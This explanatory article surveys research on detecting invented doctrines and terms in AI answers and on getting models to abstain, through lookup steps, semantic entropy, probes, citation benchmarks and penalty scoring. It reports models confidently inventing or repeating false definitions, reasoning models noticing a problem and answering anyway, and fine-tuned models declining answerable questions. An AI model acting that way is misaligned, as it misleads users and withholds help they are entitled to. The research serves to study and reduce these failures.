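3. Search a trusted collection of texts for the exact name, then for near matches such as other spellings and word orders.
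4. Find an authoritative source that uses the name, such as a judgment, a clinical guideline or a standard textbook.
5. Read that source and test whether it supports the claim.

The claim has to stay with the name throughout, because a real name attached to a false claim passes the first four steps. Step 2 has to be a separate question because models explain many names that they would flag as doubtful if asked directly. Asking it in a new conversation also keeps the model from agreeing with its earlier answer.

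### Checking "reversion nullius"

The answer about the field contains the name "reversion nullius" and the claim that land given to a body that no longer exists returns to the giver's heirs. For step 2, the user could ask, "Is there a legal doctrine called reversion nullius?"

A model's "yes" is weak evidence that a principle exists. When Jung and Gonen asked six small open models whether their 725 invented legal terms existed, the share of terms accepted ranged from 6% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 38% for Gemma 3 12B. A "no" is stronger evidence that a term is invented, but cautious models also give that answer for real terms that are rare. Replies that don't confirm a term can still contain errors. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such abstentions by hand and found false information in 11. In one, Mistral 7B correctly questioned the "Delta Air train crash" but then described a collision involving a Delta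 shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

In step 3, the exact phrase has no match in the Dolma corpus, because Jung and Gonen would have discarded it if it had. The near matches "reversion", "terra nullius" and "res nullius" are real, but none of them means what the answer claims. Searching for the claim instead of the name is more useful. It could lead to the "possibility of reverter", an interest in American property law that returns land to the giver when an event named in the deed happens, or to *bona vacantia*, the English rule that ownerless property passes to the Crown.

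Step 4 fails because lawyers do not use the phrase "reversion nullius", so there is no source to read in step 5. The name gives the claim no support, but the claim could still be true and needs testing. If the club was an English company, for example, its land would normally have passed to the Crown when the club dissolved, and the heir would not own the fenced field. If the deed contained the right condition, however, the heir might own it.

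### Corpus and web lookup

A corpus is a fixed collection of texts, so the person searching it can know what it contains and when it ends. Even an exact search involves choices. The search tool that Jung and Gonen used is case-sensitive, so they added up the matches for four versions of each name. They counted a name as existing if it had even one match, so they discarded 3,402 candidates that had appeared exactly once.

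This strict rule suits a benchmark, because a real term among the invented ones would spoil the results. It works less well for a person checking advice, who should read the match before accepting the name, because a single match could be a typing error or a sentence where the words happen to appear together.

Near matches need even more care. Jung and Gonen asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to write variants of 2,260 invented names without changing their meaning, and found at least one variant in Dolma for 156 of the names (6.9%). They inspected 42 of these by hand, and in 13 the variant named a different concept. "Vibration coefficients", for example, does not mean the same as the invented "vibratory coefficients". A program that accepted every near match would approve some invented names, while one that accepted only exact matches would reject real names that differed only by a hyphen or a plural.

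Web search reaches newer and more obscure material and often helps chatbots reject invented names, but Jung and Gonen describe three situations in which errors remain. A search for a rare term may return a few pages, but a model that learned little about the term in training may still explain it wrongly. Searches in languages other than English may find too little, which makes models doubt real concepts. Some organizations can't let a model search the web because of privacy, security or cost. Hospitals and security agencies are likely examples, and mistakes there can be especially serious.

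A failed search can also look like a search that found nothing. When Jung and Gonen had Gemini check the same 2,260 names with Google Search, 34 requests ended in errors and 116 returned an empty response. A program that treated an empty response as "no such term" would have reached that conclusion 116 times without evidence.

A check that only counts matches can approve an invented name if someone has planted a page that uses it, as the bixonimania experiment showed. A page that openly calls a term invented can also produce a match. "Reversion nullius" now appears in the PhantomBench paper as an example of an invented term, so a program looking for one match on the web could find that paper and approve the name.

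When a search for the name finds matches, it helps to check where they come from, because ten websites that copy one blog post amount to one source. A name is much more likely to be real if unconnected authors used it before chatbots became common, and if at least some of them work in the relevant field. For a legal doctrine, the best evidence is a court decision that applied it, rather than one that quoted it from a lawyer's brief to reject it.

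### Comparing several answers

Some methods need no outside source. The best known is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning over several attempts. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that a model without the relevant knowledge will give arbitrary answers, which change from one attempt to the next.

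The method first collects about ten answers to one question. A second model then compares them and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. The last step measures how spread out the answers are across the groups:

> SE = −Σ P(C) × log₂ P(C)

C is a group of answers with the same meaning, and P(C) is its probability. The full method calculates P(C) from the model's probabilities for the words it generated. A simpler version estimates P(C) as the share of answers that fall in group C. It works about as well and needs only the text of the answers, so you can use it with a closed chatbot.

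Suppose a user asks ten times what reversion nullius means. Four answers say that the land returns to the giver's heirs, three that it goes to the state, two that anyone may claim it, and one that the gift was void from the start. The four groups contribute 0.53, 0.52, 0.46 and 0.33 bits of entropy, for a total of about 1.85. The maximum for ten answers is 3.32, reached when no two agree. A score of 1.85 is a clear warning that the model is guessing.

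Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. It scored 0.79 on average at telling wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance. Measuring variation in the wording instead of the meaning scored 0.69. The method can still group answers incorrectly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model gave the full date in some answers and only the year in others. The method put these in different groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

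Longer answers take more work to check. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's short biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. For advice about the field, the result would depend heavily on which questions the model wrote. If it asked "Who owns land given to a dissolved club?", the answers would test the rule but might not test its name. Asking "Which doctrine returns the land to the giver's heirs?" would test the name, but the question presupposes that such a doctrine exists.

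### When a model invents the same thing every time

If the land returns to the giver's heirs in all ten answers, the answers form one group. Its probability is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the semantic entropy is 0. Ten correct answers about the capital of France get the same score. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

Models fairly often repeat the same hallucination when asked the same question again. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026), Llama 3 8B answered general knowledge questions ten times each. For about 12% of its hallucinations, all ten outputs were identical, so the share for which all ten had the same meaning must be at least that high.

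Models may be especially likely to repeat a false definition of an invented principle, because its name suggests its content. "Reversion" suggests land going back to somebody, so a model could give the same false definition every time without knowing the term. Asking a different model is not an independent check either, since Zhou and colleagues found that models often agree about concepts that one of them has made up.

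In a long answer, semantic entropy is most likely to catch an invented principle where it first appears. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims that immediately followed it, in answers from four Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims, although there were nearly four times as many of them. Once a model has written that reversion nullius is a settled doctrine, it may describe the doctrine's exceptions and history quite consistently.

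Li and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training models to phrase their answers in more varied ways. The extra variety changed the meaning of answers mostly when the model was hallucinating, which made hallucinations easier to detect. For Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, the detection score rose from 0.78 to as much as 0.82. The improvement is modest, and the method requires retraining the model.

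A user can also reword the question, since some errors disappear under a different wording. Researchers use "confabulation" in two almost opposite senses. Farquhar and colleagues use it for an arbitrary error that changes between attempts. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it for a confident error that persists under every equivalent wording, and calls an error that some rewording corrects a "semantic illusion". Repeating or rewording the question will not expose an error that persists through both.

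### Probes for invented names

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers while the model writes. Unlike semantic entropy, it doesn't need repeated answers, so it can flag a name almost as soon as the name appears. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* describes how to train one.

The researchers had open models write long, detailed answers to thousands of questions, including some about landmark court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then used web search to label the names, dates and citations in each answer as supported or unsupported. From these labels, the probe learned to calculate a score for each small piece of text:

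> p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of internal numbers at that point, taken from a layer near the end of the network. The probe learns the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a probability. A name's score is the highest score among its pieces. In "reversion nullius", the probe might flag the name only at the end of "nullius", because "reversion" is an ordinary legal word.

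These are the results for long answers by Llama 3.3 70B. The last column gives the share of invented details that each method caught when it was set so that it wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones.

| Method | Detection score (0.5 is chance) | Invented details caught |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adapted to long answers | 0.71 | 39% |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with small changes to the model | 0.90 | 72% |

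The stronger probe did about as well on medical questions of a kind it had not seen in training. However, it adds trainable parts to the model, which can change what the model writes. The researchers limited this by penalizing changes during training, which made detection slightly worse.

The labels were also imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with Claude on 84%. In a separate test, the researchers inserted errors, and the labeling system caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. The probe's scores therefore measure agreement with fairly noisy labels.

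Probes work less well when every name is real and only the relationship between them is false. An answer saying that *terra nullius* lets anyone move into an empty house contains no invented name to flag. The probe's training labels sometimes covered such whole phrases, but the method was not designed for them.

Most users of a commercial chatbot can't see its internal numbers, but a probe could instead be applied to an open model as it processes the chatbot's text. When the researchers tried this among five open models, detection scores usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. The test doesn't show how well this would work on the strongest closed models. The researchers also consider their probes too unreliable for practical use. When they used a probe to stop answers that looked risky, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also blocked about half of the correct answers.

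### Whether a source supports the claim

Finding a real source is only step 4. In law, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose judging AI answers by "legal warrant", the relation between a claim and the authority offered for it. A claim has warrant if the authority meets five conditions:

- It exists.
- It applies in the relevant place and to the facts of the case.
- It is current on the date in question.
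- It has the status that the answer gives it, so a dissenting opinion is not presented as binding law.
- It supports what the answer claims.

In one example, a person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. The deadline is 60 days under Rule 4(a)(1)(B) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, because a federal agency is a party. An answer could wrongly say yes and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A), which is real, current and about the right subject but covers ordinary civil cases. The person might then give up an appeal that is still possible.

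The test applies only to claims that could change what somebody does, such as "the field is yours, and you may fence it." A general remark like "legal deadlines vary" needs no authority. The answer about the field cites nothing, so a reviewer would record that it offers no authority for its main claim. An ordinary citation check would miss this because there is no citation to check.

When authority is missing, Taranukhin and Shwartz want the model to give the part of the answer it can support and ask for the facts it needs, instead of automatically refusing. In the field example, the model could explain that ownership depends on the deed and ask which country the land is in and what kind of organization the club was.

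The researchers tried the scheme on 18 short answers to six legal questions. For each question, one answer stated a default rule, one was a broad refusal, and one was more careful. All 18 passed the tests of whether their sources were real and relevant, but five of the six default answers failed the full test. All six refusals failed as responses because each withheld something useful. The researchers wrote the answers themselves to show that the scoring could separate these cases, so the results don't measure how often real models fail.

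The method is also slow. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that 250 questions would take 125 to 250 hours of expert work. A model could do some of this work, but they want a legally trained person to confirm its judgments on high-risk claims.

### How well models check citations

Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested whether models could do the last part of this work. Their benchmark, PARCEL, contains 3,396 short claims about 85 decisions of New York's highest court. The claims imitate the notes lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense". A quarter of the claims are supported by the decision, half contradict it, and a quarter add something it does not mention. Seven models received the full text of each decision and had to sort the claims into these groups.

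Overall accuracy ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Gemini 3 Flash. Together, the seven models wrongly accepted 15.4% of the claims that added information missing from the document, compared with 4.3% of the claims that contradicted it. A model can reject a contradiction by finding the sentence it conflicts with, but to reject an addition it has to establish that nothing in a long document supports it.

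The hardest additions were "phantom citations", in which the claim mentions a relevant-sounding precedent that the decision never cites. The models classified 72% of these correctly on average, with Gemini 3 Flash at 95% and Llama 3.3 70B at 24%. An invented doctrine attributed to a real judgment would pose a similar problem, although PARCEL does not test this directly.

Some errors came from information the models had learned in training. One decision mentioned a violation of section 600(2)(a) of New York's traffic law, which covers leaving the scene of an accident in which somebody was injured. The claim being checked described the case as one about that offense. Most of the models labeled the claim as supported, which Demir and Canbaz count as an error because the description is not in the decision. A lawyer might reasonably disagree about this example, but relying on outside information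 could also lead a model to approve a citation because the rule is true, even though the rule doesn't appear in the cited case.

The high scores come with two reservations. A model generated the claims, probably Gemini 3 Flash, which Demir and Canbaz had used to collect examples from real briefs. If so, that could have helped Gemini recognize the altered claims. Every model also received the right document, whereas someone checking real advice has to find it first.

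Demir and Canbaz suggest combining several models, since there were only eight claims that all seven got wrong. By their own figures, though, a simple majority vote looks less promising. At least four models were wrong on 158 claims (4.7%), so a majority vote would have been right on about 95%, slightly less than Gemini 3 Flash alone.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can be fairly accurate and still produce mostly false alarms if invented principles are rare. Suppose a program checks 1,000 named principles from AI advice, of which 20 (2%) are invented. If it catches 70% of the invented ones and wrongly flags 10% of the real ones, roughly like the stronger probe above, it flags 14 invented principles and 98 real ones. The 2% is an illustration, because nobody has measured the true share.

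The program catches 14 of the 20 invented names. It also flags 98 of the 980 real ones. Of its 112 alarms, 98 are false, or 87.5%. In general:

> share of alarms that are false = f(1 − q) / [f(1 − q) + rq]

Here q is the share of names that are invented, r is the share of invented names that the program catches, and f is the share of real names that it wrongly flags. With r at 70% and f at 10%, the result depends heavily on q:

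| Invented names per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 99 | 93% |
| 20 | 14 | 98 | 87.5% |
| 100 | 70 | 90 | 56% |
| 500 | 350 | 50 | 12.5% |

A test in which half the names are invented would therefore make this program look much more useful than it would be in practice. PhantomBench's main test is more extreme, because nearly every name in it is invented, which leaves almost no real names for the program to flag by mistake.

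Lowering the rate of false alarms helps more than catching a few extra inventions. If the program caught all 20 invented names but still flagged 10% of the real ones, 83% of its alarms would be false. If it caught only 14 but flagged 1% of the real ones, 41% of its alarms would be false, or about 10 in total. Citation checks seem to have a lower false-alarm rate. Together, the models in PARCEL wrongly rejected only 2.2% of supported claims, though they were given the source.

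The order of the checks also matters. A program that deleted every name it flagged would remove 98 real principles along with 14 invented ones. If a person looked up the 112 flagged names before anything was deleted, and found a source for 95% of the real ones, about five real names would be left without a source, along with the 14 invented ones. That is far less work than looking up all 1,000 names, but the six invented names that the program missed would stay in the advice.

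This calculation is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that flagged names are as easy to look up as any others. A detector is more likely to flag a real name if it is obscure, and obscure names are also the hardest to find in a corpus or on the web. Some will belong to small legal systems or minority religious schools, whose users already get less reliable answers.

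## Getting models to admit that they do not know a term

When a model abstains, the reader does not have to look up a doubtful name. Researchers have tried to make models abstain by changing how they score, train and prompt them.

### Scoring that rewards abstention

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so guessing always pays.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. An abstention still scores 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the average score for answering is:

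> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is above t. At t = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points:

| Chance of being right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip. The version published in *Nature* uses 3.)

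Suppose a model gives "reversion nullius" a 60% chance of being a real doctrine, and its own definition an 80% chance of being right if the doctrine is real. The definition then has a 48% chance of being right. The model should give the definition on an ordinary test, but abstain if the test sets a confidence threshold of 50% or 75%.

Threshold scoring does less about names that the model coins, unless the grader also checks every named authority and penalizes the false ones.

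Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Tests such as India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT have used them and told students the rule in advance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, call a question that states how it will be scored an "open rubric".

One experiment used 4,326 short factual questions to test how scoring affects a developer's choices. The example was a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who wanted a high score would leave it out. When the question stated a penalty of one point per error, the safeguard raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30.

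The models in the same experiment were overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

### What developers have adopted

Anthropic has adopted a simple form of penalty scoring. According to Kalai and colleagues, its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report published with the model) uses a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. This is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how models should behave, ranks right answers first, then no answer, then wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues call this ranking vague because it doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

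Both approaches apply to whole answers, so they leave open what a model should do when sound advice contains one invented doctrine. Scoring with several stated thresholds still seems to be used only in research.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Rewarding abstention in a test helps only if models respond to the reward. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on factual questions. These are the average abstention rates under different instructions. All but the last instruction stated a threshold of 0.75.

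| Instruction | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Threshold in the original wording | 20% |
| Threshold expressed as point penalties | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the threshold | 35% and 10% |
| Threshold plus a request for a brief reply | 9% |
| Threshold plus "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |
| Permission to abstain, no threshold | 55% |

The wording strongly affected how often the models abstained, while the threshold had little effect. With the "I abstain" line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, raising the threshold made the models abstain slightly less.

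Much of the extra abstention was unnecessary. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 0.5, the final version of OLMo 3 7B declined 483 of 500 questions. When instructed never to abstain, it answered 32% of those 483 correctly.

The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to the threshold, so this failure may not apply to the best current systems. But wording matters for large models too. When Münch and colleagues gave models the option of answering "NA", GPT-5 rejected 97.5% of invented bacteria and Grok 4 rejected 96%. GPT-5 accepted about two thirds of the false details in Omar's medical cases when it had neither such an option nor a warning. The tests cover different subjects, but the contrast suggests a user should tell the model what to say when it doesn't know a term.

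### Training models to abstain

An instruction works only while it is in the prompt. Training can teach a model to abstain without one, and the simplest way is to show it examples of when to answer and when to decline.

Moon made such examples from 2,276 trivia questions, using stated thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. For each question, he estimated the probability that OLMo 3's own answer was right. If this was above the threshold, the example showed the model answering. Otherwise, it showed the model abstaining.

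The trained model abstained far more but didn't follow the thresholds consistently. It answered 31% of new questions at a threshold of 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At a threshold of 0.75 it answered 1% of questions, but when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered at least 93%. Training with four thresholds instead of two mostly fixed the inconsistency between thresholds, but not the effect of asking for a short reply.

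*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) found another weakness in learning from examples. Models trained to answer or decline questions about what a robot sees gave the same response to a question whatever the scene showed. They had learned to react to particular words, such as "who" and "design", and a program that read only the question did just as well. A model trained to reject made-up legal terms might learn to reject every Latin phrase, including real terms such as *terra nullius*.

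Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards instead of example answers. In TruthRL, for example, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1, so the break-even point is again a 0.5 chance of being right. Researchers have also tried to train one model to follow any confidence threshold by varying the penalty from question to question, but the model did not learn to follow it.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trace that failure to GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO has the model attempt each question several times. It subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, of which five are abstentions and five are errors:

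| Threshold | Rewards | Average | Standard deviation | Adjusted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 and −3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | +1 and −1 |
| 0.9 | 0 and −9 | −4.5 | 4.5 | +1 and −1 |

The penalty has tripled, but the adjusted rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing from the difference. He and colleagues therefore removed the division, which makes the adjusted rewards ±1.5 and ±4.5. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds so that the largest penalties would not dominate training. At a threshold of 0.9, the reward for a right answer fell from 1 to 0.1 and the penalty for an error fell from 9 to 0.9. The break-even point stayed at 90%.

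A small Qwen3 model was trained on 30,000 questions in mathematics and general knowledge. On eight benchmarks, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it declined to answer from about 19% to 49%. The share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, which is still short of the 90% that the user asked for.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves the threshold out of the prompt and trains the model to report its confidence along with its answer. The reward is:

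> reward = c − (s − c)²

One scoring rule penalizes a wrong answer by the square of the model's stated confidence, so a wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.81, and the same answer given with 10% confidence scores −0.01. A developer could then hide any definition whose stated confidence fell below a chosen level.

Training a model to abstain may take very little data. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trains on a single unanswerable question. One copy of the model receives a two-sentence instruction about abstaining, and another learns to respond the same way without the instruction. Cases in which the model noticed a problem in its reasoning but answered anyway fell nearly tenfold.

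It isn't clear how well any of this works on invented terms. He and colleagues tested mathematics, science and general knowledge, and Moon used factual questions with known answers. Those tests require a model to judge whether it knows an answer, but not whether there is anything to know, as it must with reversion nullius. The skills may overlap, since models in PhantomBench treated invented terms much like rare real ones. An obvious next step would be to test these trained models on PhantomBench's terms.

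### How reasoning training can weaken abstention

Some training has the opposite effect. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 sets of questions, many of which a model should not answer definitively. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out essential information. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog and provides the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

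Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where it made the models better at answerable questions. The reasoning models often made up information that was missing from the question. Their written reasoning expressed more doubt than their final answers, so they sometimes noted the problem with a question and then answered it anyway.

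The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, published a version from each stage of training. Training on example answers and human preferences mostly improved abstention, but reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, then made it worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut correctness teaches models to give a definite answer to everything.

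*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same gap in abstention between reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning models wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. Rewarding shorter, more efficient reasoning improved abstention. AbstentionOPSD also roughly halved the length of reasoning on unanswerable questions. Reasoning training therefore weakens abstention in many models, but further training can restore at least some of it.

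### The cost of abstaining too often

A low hallucination rate means little without a measure of how often the model declines questions about real terms. A model that replied "I don't know that term" to every question would never accept an invented doctrine, but it would also be useless.

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured both rates in 13 models from 2024. They made 8,000 false names by mixing parts of real names for animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, such as "Penapis lusitanica". They also had language models make up businesses, events and products, and kept only the names that a web search did not find. The mixed names were harder to reject. GPT-4o accepted 66% of them, but only 19% of the made-up businesses, events and products.

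For comparison, the models answered 5,000 questions based on Wikipedia, such as who played flute on the song "Living in the Material World". The difference column below shows how much more often each model declined the invented names:

| Model | Declined invented names | Declined real questions | Difference | Real questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 4% | 54 points | 53% |
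| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70% | 16% | 54 points | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | 20% | 39 points | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 57% | 36 points | 32% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63% | 57% | 6 points | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 14% | 8% | 6 points | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 83% | 4 points | 9% |

Llama 3.1 8B rarely accepted invented names, but it declined real questions almost as often as invented ones. A user can therefore infer very little from its "I don't know" about whether a name exists. GPT-4o accepted three times as many invented names, but it was 14 times as likely to decline an invented name as a real question, so users had good reason to be suspicious of a name when it abstained.

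The comparison is rough because the two tests involve different tasks, such as describing an animal in one and naming the flute player on a song in the other. Declining a real question can also be honest, since a model may not have learned every fact on Wikipedia. When Llama 3.1 8B answered the real questions, it was wrong 48% of the time.

A model can also reject invented names without recognizing that they are invented. Google's Gemma models declined to discuss the invented medicines because they declined to discuss any medicines. In PhantomBench, several of the models that rejected the most invented terms were also unusually reluctant to answer questions about real ones.

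Training a model to admit what it doesn't know can also make it decline questions it could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (2026) used questions accompanied by retrieved documents to test three models that developers had fine-tuned for better abstention. One with 7 billion parameters correctly declined 90% of unanswerable questions, up from 57% before the fine-tuning. But it attempted only 43% of answerable questions, and its accuracy on all answerable questions fell from 58% to 25%. Before the fine-tuning, it had correctly answered about half of the answerable questions that it later declined.

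The right balance depends on how much harm each mistake does. A person about to fence a field loses little if the model declines to explain a real doctrine and suggests asking a solicitor. A doctor who asks about a rare but real disease could lose valuable time if the model declines to explain it. To choose sensibly between two models, developers need to know how often each one makes both mistakes, preferably measured on real and invented terms from the same field and with the same wording.

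### Errors inside abstaining answers

Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstaining answers by hand and found that 23 (35.9%) made specific claims about related subjects. All 11 answers with false information were among those 23, making up 47.8% of that group and 17.2% of the 64. Because the sample is small, the true share of abstaining answers with false information could plausibly be from 10% to 28%.

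These errors arise because a model that doesn't recognize a term often tries to help by looking for something similar that the user might have meant. Qwen 3 8B doubted that there had been a "Delta Air train crash", but then claimed that a train derailment had briefly grounded a Delta plane in Atlanta in 2017. A model might similarly tell someone asking about "reversion nullius" that it doesn't know the doctrine, but that a "possibility of reverter" always returns gifts of land to the family. Possibility of reverter is a real term, but the stated rule is false, and admitting ignorance of the first term makes the false rule easier to believe.

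In some answers, a model expresses doubt but still treats the invented name as real. Bang and colleagues quote a Claude model that described the invented "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that this was all it could confidently provide. The model was cautious about giving further details but did not question whether the plant existed.

Scoring an answer only as an abstention or a hallucination hides these differences. A better test would record whether the model rejected the name and check its other claims separately. A model could also just say that it doesn't know the term and ask where the user found it. That would avoid most of these errors, but it would also remove the correct suggestions that help someone who has misspelled a real name.

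### Instructions for developers and users

Developers and users can't usually retrain a commercial model, but they can tell it how to handle unfamiliar names. Researchers have tested some kinds of instruction, while others are only sensible advice:

| Instruction | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Say so if you don't know | Tested. Often raises abstention, sometimes far too much |
| The question may contain an error | Tested on medical cases. Cut acceptance of false details |
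| Give the reason without naming a principle | Apparently untested |
| Mark any name that you coined | Apparently untested |
| Cite a source for each named principle, or leave out the name | Apparently untested |

The best general evidence comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who wrote a system prompt (a standing instruction that a developer places before the conversation) describing when the model should not give a definite answer. With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, without a significant increase in unnecessary abstentions. Harsher wording is riskier. The FiqhQA prompt that threatened the model with jail suppressed many useful answers in Arabic, while GPT-4o never declined a question in English. Requests for brevity also need some care because they made the small models in Moon's study abstain less.

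None of these tests measured whether an instruction keeps a model from coining names. Telling a model to admit ignorance may do nothing about coined names, because a model that answers a question about a field has no unfamiliar term to admit to. Instructions about naming address that problem more directly:

> *(Illustration)* Explain the reason for your advice in plain words. Name a doctrine, test or syndrome only if you can cite a source that uses the name. If you make up a label, say that you made it up. If you don't know a term in my question, tell me before you answer.

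Asking for the reason in plain words should help even if the model ignores the other instructions, because an unsupported claim is easier to spot when it has no name attached. But a user who never learns the name of a real doctrine can't look it up or mention it to a solicitor.

A model can mark the names it invents only if it can tell which ones they are. Models sometimes can, at least afterwards. When Rips asked, the model that kept writing "actorive" admitted that the word wasn't real. Anthropic's advice to keep made-up labels out of final summaries relies on the same ability, but a model may miss a name it has mistaken for an established one.

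The rule to cite a source or leave out the name could backfire, because a model can invent the source too. In the Japanese bar exam study, two thirds of the precedents models cited were wrong. The rule is safer when the model can search a trusted collection and has to quote the passage that uses the name, so the reader can check it.

Researchers could test these instructions by asking several models for legal, medical and religious advice, with and without each instruction, and having experts look up every named principle in the answers. They would need to count both the real and the invented names that disappeared, since an instruction that removed both equally would only make the advice vaguer.
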